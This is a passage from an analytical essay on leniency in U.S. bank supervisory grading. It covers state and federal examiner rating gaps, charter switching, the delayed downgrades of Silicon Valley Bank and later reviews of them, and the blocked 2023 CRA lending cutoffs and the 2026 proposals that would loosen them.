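| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 2,730 | 69% | 31% |

Federal examiners downgraded banks 1.6 times as often as state examiners, though Agarwal and colleagues summarize this as almost twice as often. For downgrades to a 3 or worse, which matter most because they take away a bank's passing grade, the ratio was 2.2 to 1. The gap with state examiners was wider for the Federal Reserve (2.7 to 1 for all downgrades) than for the FDIC (1.5 to 1).

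State examiners partly reversed the federal downgrades. On average, a bank's grade worsened by 0.07 points at a federal examination and improved by 0.05 points at the state examination that followed.

Banks behaved differently during federal turns too. They reported slightly more bad loans, held slightly more capital and earned slightly less, but their lending grew at the same rate. Some of these changes began up to two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. If banks made improvements because a stricter examiner was coming, the real difference in strictness is probably larger than the difference in grades.

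### What happened to the leniently graded banks

We can't tell from a gap between two examiners' ratings which examiner is right, because the federal examiners could be too harsh. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked at what happened to the banks.

In states where the bank failure rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal grades was about 40% wider. An individual bank whose past gap was one standard deviation larger was about 40% more likely to become a "problem bank", meaning one with a composite grade of 4 or 5. Complicated banks might both divide examiners and get into trouble more often, but the link remained after the economists controlled for how much the two supervisors had disagreed in either direction.

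This evidence is suggestive but partly circular. "Problem bank" is itself a grade, so a bank where federal examiners have long been harsh may reach a 4 partly because they are harsh. Actual failures would be a better test, but they were too rare for the bank-level analysis. When Agarwal and colleagues put four state-level measures of bank distress into one regression, the link with failure rates disappeared while the link with problem-bank rates remained. This may not mean much, because the two measures overlap heavily. The researchers also warn against a causal reading.

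Agarwal and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on the alternating turns. Before the rotation began, state-chartered banks faced both supervisors in every cycle, and afterwards they saw a federal examiner only every other time. Their grades improved by 0.08 points relative to those of similar national banks and thrifts, whose supervision had not changed. The state-chartered banks also reported fewer bad loans. The researchers read both changes as signs of weaker supervision, though fewer bad loans could also mean the banks had better loans.

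It seems more likely that state examiners were slow to act than that federal examiners were too strict. The steady loan growth during federal turns also supports this, at least over the year or so that a turn lasts.

### Why state examiners were more lenient

The gap varied a lot between states, so Agarwal and colleagues could check which features of a state went with a wide one.

The gap between state and federal ratings depended most on the local economy. It widened by about 50% when a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, and by about 20% when house price growth was one standard deviation lower. State examiners were therefore most forgiving when banks were most likely to be in trouble. This fits the idea that they wanted to protect local jobs and lending, which concern a federal agency less.

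Examiner skill also seems to have mattered. States whose examiners had more experience had smaller gaps, and so did states that spent more of their budgets on training, although the training effect was weak. Total budget size and the number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

There was little sign of corruption. The gap was no wider in states where courts convicted more officials of corruption, or in states with weaker conflict-of-interest rules. It was wider where state and local governments spent more per person, which some earlier research links to corruption. Agarwal and colleagues give this little weight, which seems right because governments spend heavily for many reasons.

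To test whether the revolving door made examiners lenient, the economists collected the online CVs of former state examiners and calculated how many had moved to jobs in finance. States where many had made that move were stricter, the opposite of what we would expect if examiners gave lenient grades to win future jobs. The economists concluded that banks and other financial firms hire good examiners, and that good examiners find more problems.

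This result counts against the job-offer theory but doesn't rule it out. The same number is used to measure both temptation and skill, so a larger effect of skill could mask a real effect of temptation. The test also can't detect a temptation that is equally strong in every state.

Whether dependence on fees makes state examiners more lenient remains an open question. State banking departments charge the banks they supervise fees that rise with a bank's assets, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for these examinations. State examiners were more lenient with larger banks, by about 30% for each standard deviation of size. In their first draft, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) suggested that states might be going easy on large banks to keep their fees, and the abstract listed capture as a possible explanation for the differences. They called their evidence "far from conclusive".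 By 2013 they had decided that it could not separate the explanations, because large banks also employ more local people, are harder to understand and can more easily move to another regulator. The later versions find no support for corruption or the revolving door as the cause, but this does not rule out an effect from the states' dependence on fees.

### The state supervisors' objections

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the state regulators' association, wrote to the four economists about the first draft. It complained that nobody had consulted the states and said the study reflected a misunderstanding of how examinations work (CSBS 2012).

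CSBS said state and federal examiners coordinate closely, whichever of them leads. In joint examinations they decide the grade together, so nobody can credit it to one agency. This is fair, but it doesn't explain the gap, because shared decisions should make the two sets of grades more alike, so the true difference would be larger than the measured one. The results also held when the economists left out the larger FDIC-supervised banks, where joint examinations are normal. Coordination could create a false gap if federal examiners tended to take the lead at banks heading for a downgrade, but a fixed schedule should mostly prevent that.

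CSBS was right that regulators often lowered grades between examinations during the financial crisis, although the draft assumed that grades don't change in that period. The 2013 version says in one place that they rarely change, but elsewhere it still treats them as fixed until the next examination.

The draft's evidence on upgrades was mixed. In the draft, the FDIC made 58% of the upgrades at the banks it shared with the states, so it seemed more willing than the states to change grades in either direction. In the 2013 version, its share was 46%. The draft found no sign that state examiners systematically overturned federal decisions, while the later version found that they did to some degree. The finding about downgrades is similar in both versions, so it deserves more trust than the finding about upgrades.

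The best objection in the letter is that a harsher grade isn't necessarily more accurate. CSBS argued that state examiners know local conditions and often get a bank to fix a problem without lowering its rating. The data on problem banks are only a partial answer to this, for the reasons already given.

CSBS also thought it absurd to accuse the states of capture when federal regulators had been so gentle with the largest banks. It quoted FDIC minutes from November 2008, when the government was discussing a rescue of Citigroup. Citigroup's liquidity grade was a 3, although the OCC was close to having to shut the company's national banks. OCC head John Dugan explained that the grade anticipated the effect of the rescue. FDIC chair Sheila Bair replied that her agency did not grade liquidity that way at other banks.

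The states had an obvious interest in shifting attention elsewhere, and this is only one case. But it points to a limit of the rotation study, which measures the difference between two supervisors. If banks had captured both to the same degree, the difference would be zero. The largest national banks, where federal capture would matter most, were also never in the rotation.

### Strict and lenient examiners within one agency

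Grades also depend on who does the examination. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) between 2005 and 2023. Only the Federal Reserve grades these companies, again from 1 to 5. The researchers, who work in the Federal Reserve System, predicted each grade from the company's previous grade and its financial data. They treated the difference between the actual and predicted grades as unexpected strictness or leniency.

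They then averaged the gaps between each examiner's actual and predicted grades at all the other companies he or she had examined. An examiner who had been one grade tougher than predicted elsewhere was about a quarter of a grade (0.246) tougher at the next company, after allowing for the company's identity and finances, and the year. Tough examiners did not start with worse-rated companies, so assignment doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Fees and state politics don't seem to explain it either, since all these examiners worked within the same federal system.

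Some of what looks like strictness or leniency reflects what examiners know about a company. Examiners departed further from the predicted grade when they worked on site or had an office near the company, where they could learn things that the accounts don't show. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Noise*, likewise found that grades involving examiners' discretion predicted a bank's deterioration better than a simple model using only hard data. But too much discretion added noise and no information, and moderate limits on how examiners weighted the subjective parts improved the predictions.

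Closeness to a bank could also make examiners more lenient, if familiarity leads to capture. An appendix to the study by Beyhaghi and colleagues contains some evidence that closer examiners are, if anything, slightly harsher. At companies with similar finances, off-site examinations produced grades about 0.07 points better than on-site ones, and examiners from more distant offices gave grades 0.02 points better than those nearby. The first comparison isn't clean, because supervisors may save off-site examinations for companies they already trust.

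Examiners' strictness also changed over time. Beyhaghi and colleagues conclude that examiners are lenient in booms and strict after crises, but their yearly averages only partly support this. Grades were most lenient during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, at 0.28 grades better than predicted, and the paper's appendix also describes grades in crises as more lenient. Grades were strictest in 2014, at 0.08 grades worse than predicted. They were somewhat lenient again before the bank failures of 2023, which fits the conclusion about booms.

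A better summary might be that examiners were slow to lower grades while banks were deteriorating and became strict years later. This would match how state examiners behaved when unemployment was high and contradict what CSBS told the economists, which was that public scrutiny in bad times biases examiners toward downgrades.

The prediction model makes this hard to settle. It assumes the same relationship between finances and grades across all 19 years, and the researchers' stability tests, which concerned distance and off-site work, did not check that assumption. The model also uses the previous grade as an input. If examiners overrated a company year after year, the model would predict the generous grade, and little leniency would show up in the results.

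In the year after a grade one step worse than predicted, a company's assets were about 5.9% smaller and its equity was 0.3 percentage points higher as a share of assets. After a grade one step better than predicted, most measures hardly changed, but bad loans rose by 0.1 percentage points as a share of assets, compared with an average of 1.3%. The increase remained when the researchers allowed for each examiner's usual strictness. It is small, and the loans may already have been going bad when the examiner chose to overlook them. But it is what we would expect if a false pass removes the pressure to fix a problem early.

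### Banks that change regulator

A bank that dislikes its regulator can often switch to another. It effectively selects its regulator when it chooses a national or state charter and decides whether to join the Federal Reserve System (Rosen, 2005). Whalen (2002) describes one view that competing for banks may push regulators to be more efficient, and another that it may produce "competition in laxity".

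Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, is a well-known example. The official inquiry into the financial crisis, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 because the OCC was looking harder at its property appraisals and the Federal Reserve disliked one of its riskier types of mortgage. The rotation study also found that more new banks opened or relocated in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones.

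Many banks switch charters for more ordinary reasons. State charters usually cost less, and the Richmond Fed reported that most banks that had switched since the financial crisis were small ones moving from national to state charters. Arthur Wilmarth, a law professor, told the Richmond Fed that a small bank is "more likely to get your phone call answered" by a state regulator. That could mean better service, but easier access may also make the regulator easier to persuade.

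*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) tests whether switching charters improves a bank's rating. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because banks that switch differ from banks that stay. Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, used the fees that chartering authorities charge to help isolate the effect of the switch, since fees give a bank a reason to move that should have little to do with its health. He found that ratings improved by a large amount whether a bank moved to a national or a state charter. It therefore seems more likely that each regulator is lenient with new arrivals than that banks are finding the one lenient regulator. An auditor might similarly be lenient with a client who could take its business elsewhere.

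Banks that switched also failed more often than other banks with the same grade. We would expect this if their new regulators had overrated them, although some banks may have switched so they could take more risks.

Rezende's raw data don't show the improvement at the top of the scale. Among national banks rated 1, about 80% of those that moved to a state charter kept the rating, compared with 85% of those that stayed. Among state banks rated 1, 42% of those that moved to a national charter kept it, compared with 82% of those that stayed. These figures don't refute his result, because a bank rated 1 can't improve and the banks that moved may already have been getting weaker. But they mean the case for a higher grade after switching relies heavily on the adjustment using fees, which works only if fees affect a bank's grade solely by encouraging it to move.

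## Silicon Valley Bank: why examiners delayed the downgrade

Studies of thousands of banks suggest that examiners are slow to lower grades, but these studies can't show why a particular team kept a grade it had reason to doubt. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) is a rare case in which outsiders can follow the examiners' decisions, because after the bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve released confidential examination reports and letters going back to 2017.

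SVB served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that fund them. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds. Interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value, and start-ups began to draw down their deposits. By the end of the year, the bonds that SVB planned to hold to maturity had lost $15.2 billion in market value, and the bank had only $15.5 billion of capital. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

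On March 8, 2023, SVB's parent company announced that it had sold other bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after that. California's banking regulator closed the bank on March 10.

### Six years of grades

SVB was a state-chartered bank, so both California's regulator and the Federal Reserve supervised it. They examined it jointly, and in five successive reports from 2017 to 2021 they gave it a 1 for liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals, and a 2 for everything else. The table combines grades published by the Federal Reserve with criticisms that examiners made at the time. SVB's market risk was mainly interest-rate risk.

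| Report | Management | Liquidity | Market risk | Composite | Examiners' criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Risk management needed "significant efforts"; deposits could leave at short notice |
| April 2020 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | The independent risk team lacked authority, tools and resources |
| May 2021 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Managers reacted to some risks instead of anticipating them; growth was outpacing controls |
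| August 2022 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | The board's oversight and the risk-management program were ineffective |
| November 2022 | Not issued | Not issued | Not issued (3 planned) | Not issued | The bank's interest-rate model was unreliable |

The August 2022 downgrade was the first since at least 2017. In September, the Federal Reserve told SVB and its parent that they were no longer well managed and restricted the parent's expansion. SVB spent its last seven months with a failing composite grade, but its grades for liquidity and market risk, the two components closest to the cause of its failure, were still passing when it closed.

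SVB had exceeded its own limit for long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. Examiners noted weaknesses in this area in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but raised them only in written advice or conversation. When they met on October 11, 2022, they kept the grade at 2. SVB then told them that its interest income would fall, although its model had predicted a rise, and on November 1 they agreed to lower the grade to 3.

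The supervisors' letter of November 15 told SVB to fix the model but left out the grades, which they planned to send in early 2023. According to *Additional Topics*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, supervisors met again in January and had no concerns about the downgrade. SVB failed before they issued it.

### A new team inherits the old grades

When SVB's assets passed $100 billion, the Federal Reserve moved it from regional to large-bank supervision and set up a new team. The team's first examination, a liquidity review that began in August 2021, led to six formal findings in November, including that SVB's stress test relied on unsuitable assumptions about depositors and that its emergency funding plan was unrealistic. These practices fell short of guidance for banks of every size, so the stricter large-bank standard doesn't explain why the previous team had missed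 the problems.

The new team of examiners considered giving the parent company a failing grade for governance. But their predecessors had given passing grades to the bank in May and the parent in July. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review, staff questioned whether changing a rating so quickly was reasonable. Staff and officials in Washington agreed to delay the grades by six months and collect more evidence.

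The inherited grades deserved less deference than examiners gave them. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes the planning model that recommended how many hours examiners should spend on each risk. For SVB, it recommended 50 hours on liquidity in 2019 and again in 2020, compared with 3,920 and 2,880 hours on credit. Officials said the model had been designed for banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Examiners spent more time on SVB than the model recommended, but their total hours fell while the bank grew. During the pandemic, the Federal Reserve also classed SVB as low risk and canceled five planned examinations.

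One examiner would typically cover liquidity, interest rates and the bond portfolio. The strong liquidity grade was one reason the review was light.

### Waiting until everyone agreed

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had formal authority to set SVB's grades, but in practice its examiners sought agreement from staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and from a national committee that compared large banks. They also had to work with California's regulator.

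After delaying the downgrade in November 2021, examiners opened a governance examination in March 2022, reported its findings in May, presented the new grades to SVB's board in July and issued them on August 17. The process took nine months. When it began, the bonds SVB held to maturity had lost little of their value, about $1.3 billion at the end of 2021. A prompt downgrade would have reached managers while reducing the risk was still fairly cheap. Managers might not have reduced it even then, since the examiners' concerns at that point were about liquidity and governance.

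Officials spent more than seven months developing the enforcement agreement meant to accompany the downgrade, but it never reached the bank. The draft that the Federal Reserve released is dated March 10, 2023, the day the bank closed.

Examiners have good reason to be careful, because a mistaken downgrade can harm a sound bank, and comparing notes helps them treat similar banks alike. But the old grade stayed in force while they deliberated, and keeping it required no new evidence. To change it, they needed enough evidence to satisfy several groups of people. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* calls the approach "too deliberative".

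Staff also told the reviewers that policy had changed and that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, meet a higher standard of proof and show that they had given banks due process. No written rule required this, and the reviewers found it hard to judge how much the pressure had affected SVB.

In February 2021, after serious findings about SVB's technology, the lead examiner told the bank to expect an enforcement action. Officials then learned that the Board's lawyers would have to review the action, and they later dropped it. According to the Federal Reserve's reviewers, staff believed that policymakers would not pursue the matter. The inspector general says officials had also considered lowering the management grade to 3, though the Federal Reserve's earlier review had found no discussion of such a downgrade. If the inspector general is right, some supervisors considered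 failing SVB's management 18 months before they did so.

### Good profits and postponed rules

The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was SVB's parent company) points to two reasons the management rating stayed at 2 for so long: strong financial results and the absence of losses from weak controls. Examiners treated these as offsetting the weaknesses. But a bank can be profitable for years before a risk does any damage, and part of SVB's income came from the bonds that later ruined it.

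SVB's holdings of cash and bonds also reassured examiners. From July 2022, the bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test, and at the end of August it was about $18 billion short of what it would need over 30 days. Managers and examiners called this an "operational" shortfall, because SVB owned plenty of bonds and lacked only the arrangements to raise cash against them quickly. The reviewers considered it an apparent breach of regulation that should have led to a lower grade. In October, SVB changed its assumptions in ways that cut the 30-day requirement by about $13 billion. Examiners knew about the changes and planned to assess them in 2023.

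Stricter rules might have forced an earlier downgrade, but SVB became subject to them late. In 2018, after Congress relaxed the law, the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which delayed that supervision for SVB by at least three years. Supervisors then avoided preparing the bank too early because they feared appearing to impose large-bank standards on a smaller bank. Once SVB crossed the threshold, it had more time to comply, and its first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024.

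The reviewers calculated that under the pre-2019 rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022. A numerical breach is harder to dispute than a judgment about management, but it may not have been enough to prompt a downgrade, given how readily examiners explained away the stress-test shortfall.

### What a low grade costs an examiner

Thomas's friendly regulator hypothesis fits these delays, because examiners face a dispute as soon as they give a low grade, but a false pass harms them only if the bank later gets into trouble.

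Suppose giving a low grade causes the examiner trouble *c*. Passing the bank harms the examiner by *L*, but only if the bank fails and people blame the examiner, which happens with probability *p*. An examiner who considered nothing else would lower the grade only when *pL* > *c*. If *p* is 1%, the blame would have to be more than 100 times as bad as the trouble of giving a low grade. For the public, however, even a 1% chance of a loss like SVB's, which cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, amounts to an expected loss of $161 million.

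This is a simplification, since most examiners presumably want to do their job well, but it helps explain why consensus and inherited grades lead to delay. Having to persuade more people raises *c*, and sharing the decision lowers *L*, because no one person is clearly to blame. A downgrade soon after a pass also implies that the grade colleagues gave was wrong.

The Federal Reserve's internal assessments suggest that, before SVB failed, giving a bank an undeserved pass had few consequences for supervisors. Board staff graded the San Francisco Fed's supervision each year on a four-step scale, and from 2018 to 2022 they gave only the top two grades. In 2022 they praised the "superior ability" of the team supervising SVB. These staff also took part in rating decisions for large banks, so they were partly grading their own work.

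None of this proves that anyone at SVB made such a calculation, and the Federal Reserve's reviewers found no unethical behavior by supervisors. Being strict may have become riskier for examiners since then. In 2026, Elizabeth Warren, Ruben Gallego and other members of the Senate Banking Committee asked Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, about reports that she may have pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained to her. These are allegations, but even a rumor could make examiners more hesitant to be strict.

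### The inspector general's findings

The inspector general's staff interviewed 25 officials and found several occasions when supervisors should have lowered SVB's grades. They also found that examiners had not acted on warnings from inside the Federal Reserve. In June 2022, the Board's surveillance staff named SVB's parent among the companies with the largest unrealized bond losses and put it on a watch list for a likely downgrade. Two months later, the letter announcing SVB's new grades still described its large holdings of cash and bonds as a source of safety.

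The inspector general's interviews suggest that the regional examiners gave too much weight to SVB's financial results and excused its weak controls, while the large-bank examiners concentrated on the controls and paid too little attention to its worsening finances.

SVB's chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised his bank. This was legal. Member banks elect six of the nine directors of each regional Reserve Bank, and directors may not see confidential supervisory information or take part in supervision. The inspector general's staff heard of no case in which he had influenced SVB's treatment, but concluded that his position created the appearance of a conflict of interest.

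SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB. Officials considered removing him after they discussed downgrading the bank, but decided against it because his departure might have revealed the confidential ratings and alarmed the market. The Fed's inspector general later suggested that banks elect retired executives to these boards more often. Becker's seat looks bad, but it is weak evidence of regulatory capture, and the delays have simpler explanations.

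### Did examiners worry about the wrong things?

Another explanation is that supervisors were strict enough but focused on procedure and missed the main risk. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that SVB's grades were often unrelated to its actual risk, and that supervision had come to resemble management consulting.

SVB's 31 unresolved findings, about three times as many as at similar banks, give this view some support. Thirteen concern technology, data or information security, and only one concerns interest rates. Supervisors also postponed a full examination of interest-rate risk until 2023 to look at governance and liquidity first. But six of the findings concern liquidity, and examiners made all six in November 2021, 16 months before the run. In that case, at least, they had identified one of the bank's central weaknesses, and the problem was what they did about it.

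According to Starling, a consulting firm, Bowman took up the criticism in a speech, saying that the old approach had led examiners and the bank to "overlook or downplay" the risks that brought it down. Reuters (2026) reported in March that she had ordered an external review of the failure. Starling is leading that review. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes its aim as finding shortcomings in supervision without assigning blame.

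Critics doubted that the review would be independent. Senators wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that Starling appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, who led the 2019 loosening of the rules as vice chair for supervision. Bowman had voted for those changes.

In initial findings released in September 2026, Starling blamed a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among supervisory staff, not deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. These preliminary findings mainly assess three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell's *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026). McMurray's *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?* reports that Starling has also interviewed 16 San Francisco Fed employees.

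The 2023 and 2026 reviews both found that supervisors knew about serious problems but were slow to act, and that nobody was clearly responsible for the decision. They differ on deregulation, where each review's conclusion suited the officials in charge at the time. The 2023 review blamed policies adopted under earlier leadership, and the 2026 review cleared a policy that Bowman had supported. The shared findings therefore deserve more trust than either conclusion about deregulation.

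In testimony published on November 30, 2026, Bowman cited the external review when describing a restructuring of supervision, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026). She wants examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. That might have helped at SVB, where examiners underrated those risks until the end. But the only failing grades they issued were for weak governance, so SVB might have kept its passing grade longer if they had paid less attention to governance.

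## Two stricter bank tests, one blocked and one loosened

Examiners kept SVB's grades high even though the test would have let them fail it. Nearly every bank can also pass without leniency from examiners, if the test's writers set the passing standard at a level almost every bank already meets. American regulators have recently had two tests strict enough to fail far more banks than usual. One was the new CRA rules they adopted in October 2023, which a court blocked before examiners had graded any bank under them. The other is the Federal Reserve's rating of the largest banks, which fewer than half of them passed from 2021 onward and which the Federal Reserve relaxed in November 2025.

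### Numbers in place of adjectives

The 1995 CRA rules left examiners to decide how much lending was adequate. In 2023 the three federal bank regulators replaced part of that judgment with calculations. Waller (2023), a Federal Reserve governor who voted for the change, complained in *Statement on the Community Reinvestment Act Final Rule* that without standard metrics supervisors had "tremendous discretion" over a bank's score. Some supporters hoped the change would also reduce grade inflation by producing more failing grades, according to Pearce (2023) in *Final Rule on Community Reinvestment Act Regulations*, a memo to the FDIC's board.

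The new lending test had two steps. Examiners would first divide a bank's loans by its deposits in each area where it had branches, and compare the result with the same ratio for all banks with branches there. A bank passed this step if its ratio was at least 30% of that benchmark, according to ICBA, a trade group for community banks. That was a low bar compared with the median for comparable banks, which Thomas used when he regraded banks on a similar ratio.

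The second step concerned who got the loans. For home loans, examiners would calculate the shares that went to low-income neighborhoods, moderate-income neighborhoods, low-income borrowers and moderate-income borrowers. They would compare each share with a market benchmark, based on other lenders in the area, and a community benchmark, based on the local population. NCRC's *CRA Overhaul* gives two of the cutoffs for the market benchmark. A bank needed at least 80% of the other lenders' share to earn a Low Satisfactory, the lowest pass, and 115% to earn an Outstanding. So if other lenders made 20% of their home loans to moderate-income borrowers, a bank would need 16% to pass and 23% for the top grade. (This leaves out the community benchmark and the averaging across areas and types of loan.)

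Unlike the population figures that Thomas used, the market benchmark allows for weak local demand for loans, because other lenders in the area face the same demand. But if every lender in an area neglects poorer borrowers, the benchmark falls and they can all pass.

The regulators estimated what grades banks would have received if examiners had applied the new lending test to their actual lending from 2018 to 2020. NCRC reports the results:

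| Grade on the new lending test | Estimated share of banks |
|---|---|
| Outstanding | 10.5% |
| High Satisfactory | 47.2% |
| Low Satisfactory | 33.2% |
| Needs to Improve | 9.0% |
| Substantial Noncompliance | 0.2% |

About 9% of banks would therefore have failed. At the time, roughly 1% of banks had an overall grade of Needs to Improve, according to Bowman's *Statement on the Community Reinvestment Act Final Rule* (2023). She also pointed out that a bank graded Needs to Improve for lending could not receive a Satisfactory overall. The difference between 9% and 1% is large, although the two figures don't cover quite the same banks because small banks could stay on the old test.

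This estimate resembles Thomas's re-grading, except that the regulators produced it themselves, using a formula. It is also easier to check because the Federal Reserve published the underlying data. Thomas thought about 21% of the small banks he studied deserved to fail. But neither figure is proof that examiners had misapplied the old rules. A bank whose lending to poorer borrowers was 75% of the market benchmark would miss the new cutoff, but an honest examiner might have judged the same record adequate under the old standard.

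The actual failure rate would probably have been below 9%, because banks had until 2026 to change their lending and examiners could still depart from the formula. *Community Reinvestment Act* (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2024), the text of the rule, lists additional factors that examiners could consider when the numbers did not fairly reflect a bank's record. These factors are reasonable, since local conditions vary, but they would also have given examiners a way to pass a borderline bank. Stegman and colleagues had found a similar pattern in service grades, which were unusually generous at banks that needed them to pass.

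The lending test made up only 40% of a large bank's score, and the rest of the new examination was less strict. Community development financing made up another 40%, but the regulators set no cutoffs for it because they lacked historical data. They also decided that a bank's choice of loan and deposit products could raise its grade but never lower it. NCRC expected grades in these areas to stay inflated, but it welcomed the plan to publish numerical scores. A Satisfactory bank could score anywhere from 4.5 to 8.5, so the public would be able to tell which banks had barely passed.

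### Bowman's case against failing more banks

The Federal Reserve's board approved the rule by six votes to one, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Michelle Bowman, a governor who later became vice chair for supervision, voted against it. She thought the rule was too long and too expensive, and that parts of it exceeded the regulators' legal authority. She also argued that the regulators had treated a low failure rate as a sign that the old test was defective, and had never explained why lending once graded satisfactory should no longer be. She considered this a serious omission because a failing grade generally prevents a bank from merging.

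She was right that a low failure rate doesn't prove leniency, but it doesn't prove compliance either, and she offered little other evidence that banks were already meeting "the letter and spirit" of the law. Her demand for proof of actual shortcomings before regulators raise a standard sounds fair, but the official evidence of shortcomings consists largely of the grades. If examiners grade generously, the record will show few shortcomings, and regulators will have little to justify a stricter test. The studies by Thomas and by Stegman and colleagues offered independent evidence of inflation, though by 2023 both were more than twenty years old.

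Bowman's complaint about the benchmarks is stronger. A bank would not have known the market benchmark in advance, so it couldn't have been sure how much lending would earn a pass. Past figures would have given it a rough idea, and staff told the board that the standards were "generally attainable", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2023). Even so, a bank close to the cutoff could have failed because its competitors lent more that year.

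### A court blocks the rule on other grounds

Several bank trade groups sued the regulators in Texas in February 2024. Judge Kacsmaryk issued a preliminary injunction on March 29, which meant he thought the banks were likely to win but had not made a final decision. His opinion in *Texas Bankers Association et al v. Office of the Comptroller* (Kacsmaryk, 2024) gave two main reasons. First, the CRA covers a bank's "entire community", which he took to mean the area around its branches and other physical offices, but the 2023 rule also graded large banks in distant areas where they had made at least 150 home loans or 400 small business loans in each of the previous two years. Second, he held that the act concerns credit, so the regulators had no authority to grade deposit accounts.

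Neither reason has anything to do with the lending cutoffs, the strictest part of the rule. The regulators asked Kacsmaryk not to block the parts that the banks hadn't challenged, but he blocked the whole rule. A narrower rule that kept the old geographic areas, ignored deposit accounts and added cutoffs would have avoided both problems, though the banks might have found other grounds to sue.

The banks also told the court that delaying the rule would do little harm, because more than 98% of banks had passed their latest assessment. This argument is persuasive only if the grades are accurate, and the new test was meant partly to make them more accurate.

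They had a better argument about side effects. In a survey of community bankers that they submitted, 28.2% of respondents said they would reduce lending in some places to avoid triggering an assessment there. The survey came from a trade group that was suing over the rule, so the figure may be too high. But banks did have a reason to lend less, because a bank that stopped at 149 home loans in an area could avoid a grade there.

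The regulators appealed, but in July 2025 they proposed to withdraw the 2023 rule and restore the 1995 rules, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint proposal to rescind 2023 Community Reinvestment Act final rule* (2025). Bowman (2025), by then the vice chair for supervision, welcomed the proposal and repeated that the 2023 rule had rested on an assumption that banks weren't doing enough. A year later the OCC and FDIC asked to drop out of the appeal, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC move to exit CRA appeal* (2026). The Federal Reserve told the court that it was "close to completion" of its work on the withdrawal.

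On July 31, 2026, the OCC and FDIC proposed another set of CRA rules without the Federal Reserve. In late September, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee were still asking for more time to comment on the proposal, which is more than 400 pages long (Sanneh, 2026, *House Dems seek extended comment period on Trump CRA rewrite*). Examiners have kept using the 1995 rules, so no bank has received a grade under the 2023 cutoffs. The Federal Reserve's *Community Reinvestment Act 2023 Rulemaking* confirms that the 1995 rules are still used for the banks the Fed supervises.

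### Fewer ways to fail

The July 2026 proposal would move many banks to easier tests. Cooley's *OCC and FDIC Jointly Propose Changes to Community Reinvestment Act Regulations*, a law firm's summary, gives the new size limits:

| Type of bank | Assets under current rules | Assets under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Below $412 million | Below $1 billion |
| Intermediate | $412 million to $1.649 billion | $1 billion to $10 billion |
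| Large | Above $1.649 billion | Above $10 billion |

Only 86 banks, or about 3%, would face the full set of tests, according to *Regulators propose overhaul to law governing how banks lend* (Sweet, 2026).

The proposal would also change what counts as a pass. An intermediate bank must currently be satisfactory on both lending and community development to receive an overall Satisfactory, but under the proposal it would need to be satisfactory only on lending. A bank that is satisfactory on lending but fails on community development would go from an overall fail to a pass, even if its lending stayed the same and its examiner was as strict as before.

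The proposal could matter a good deal because it removes a requirement of the kind that banks have failed most often. In the large-bank grades that Stegman and colleagues collected, examiners seldom failed banks on lending but often failed them on investment, which is similar to community development. The pattern may be different for intermediate banks.

There is a decent case for the new size limits. Bowman complained in 2023 that a bank with $2 billion in assets would face essentially the same evaluation as one with $2 trillion, and regulators commonly count banks with up to $10 billion as community banks. Even the 2023 rule raised the limits somewhat, and Pearce's memo estimated that it would move about 600 banks into the small category and 130 from large to intermediate. The 2026 proposal would also let banks ask in advance whether a project counts toward their grade, which should reduce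 arguments with examiners. But Cooley's summary mentions no numerical lending cutoffs like those in the 2023 rule.

The proposal is stricter in one respect. Large banks would get credit for a community development grant only if the recipient spent no more than 15% of it on overhead. Jesse Van Tol of NCRC told the Associated Press that the changes would discourage banks from making grants, particularly in rural areas. Many of NCRC's member groups receive such grants and so have a stake in the outcome, but he may still be right. If he is, the stricter condition would reduce community development rather than increase the number of failing grades.

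### How most large banks came to pass

The Federal Reserve has a separate rating for banking groups with more than $100 billion in assets. Examiners grade their capital, liquidity and governance. Until November 2025, a deficient grade in any one of the three meant a group was not "well managed", which could prevent it from buying other banks or opening branches.

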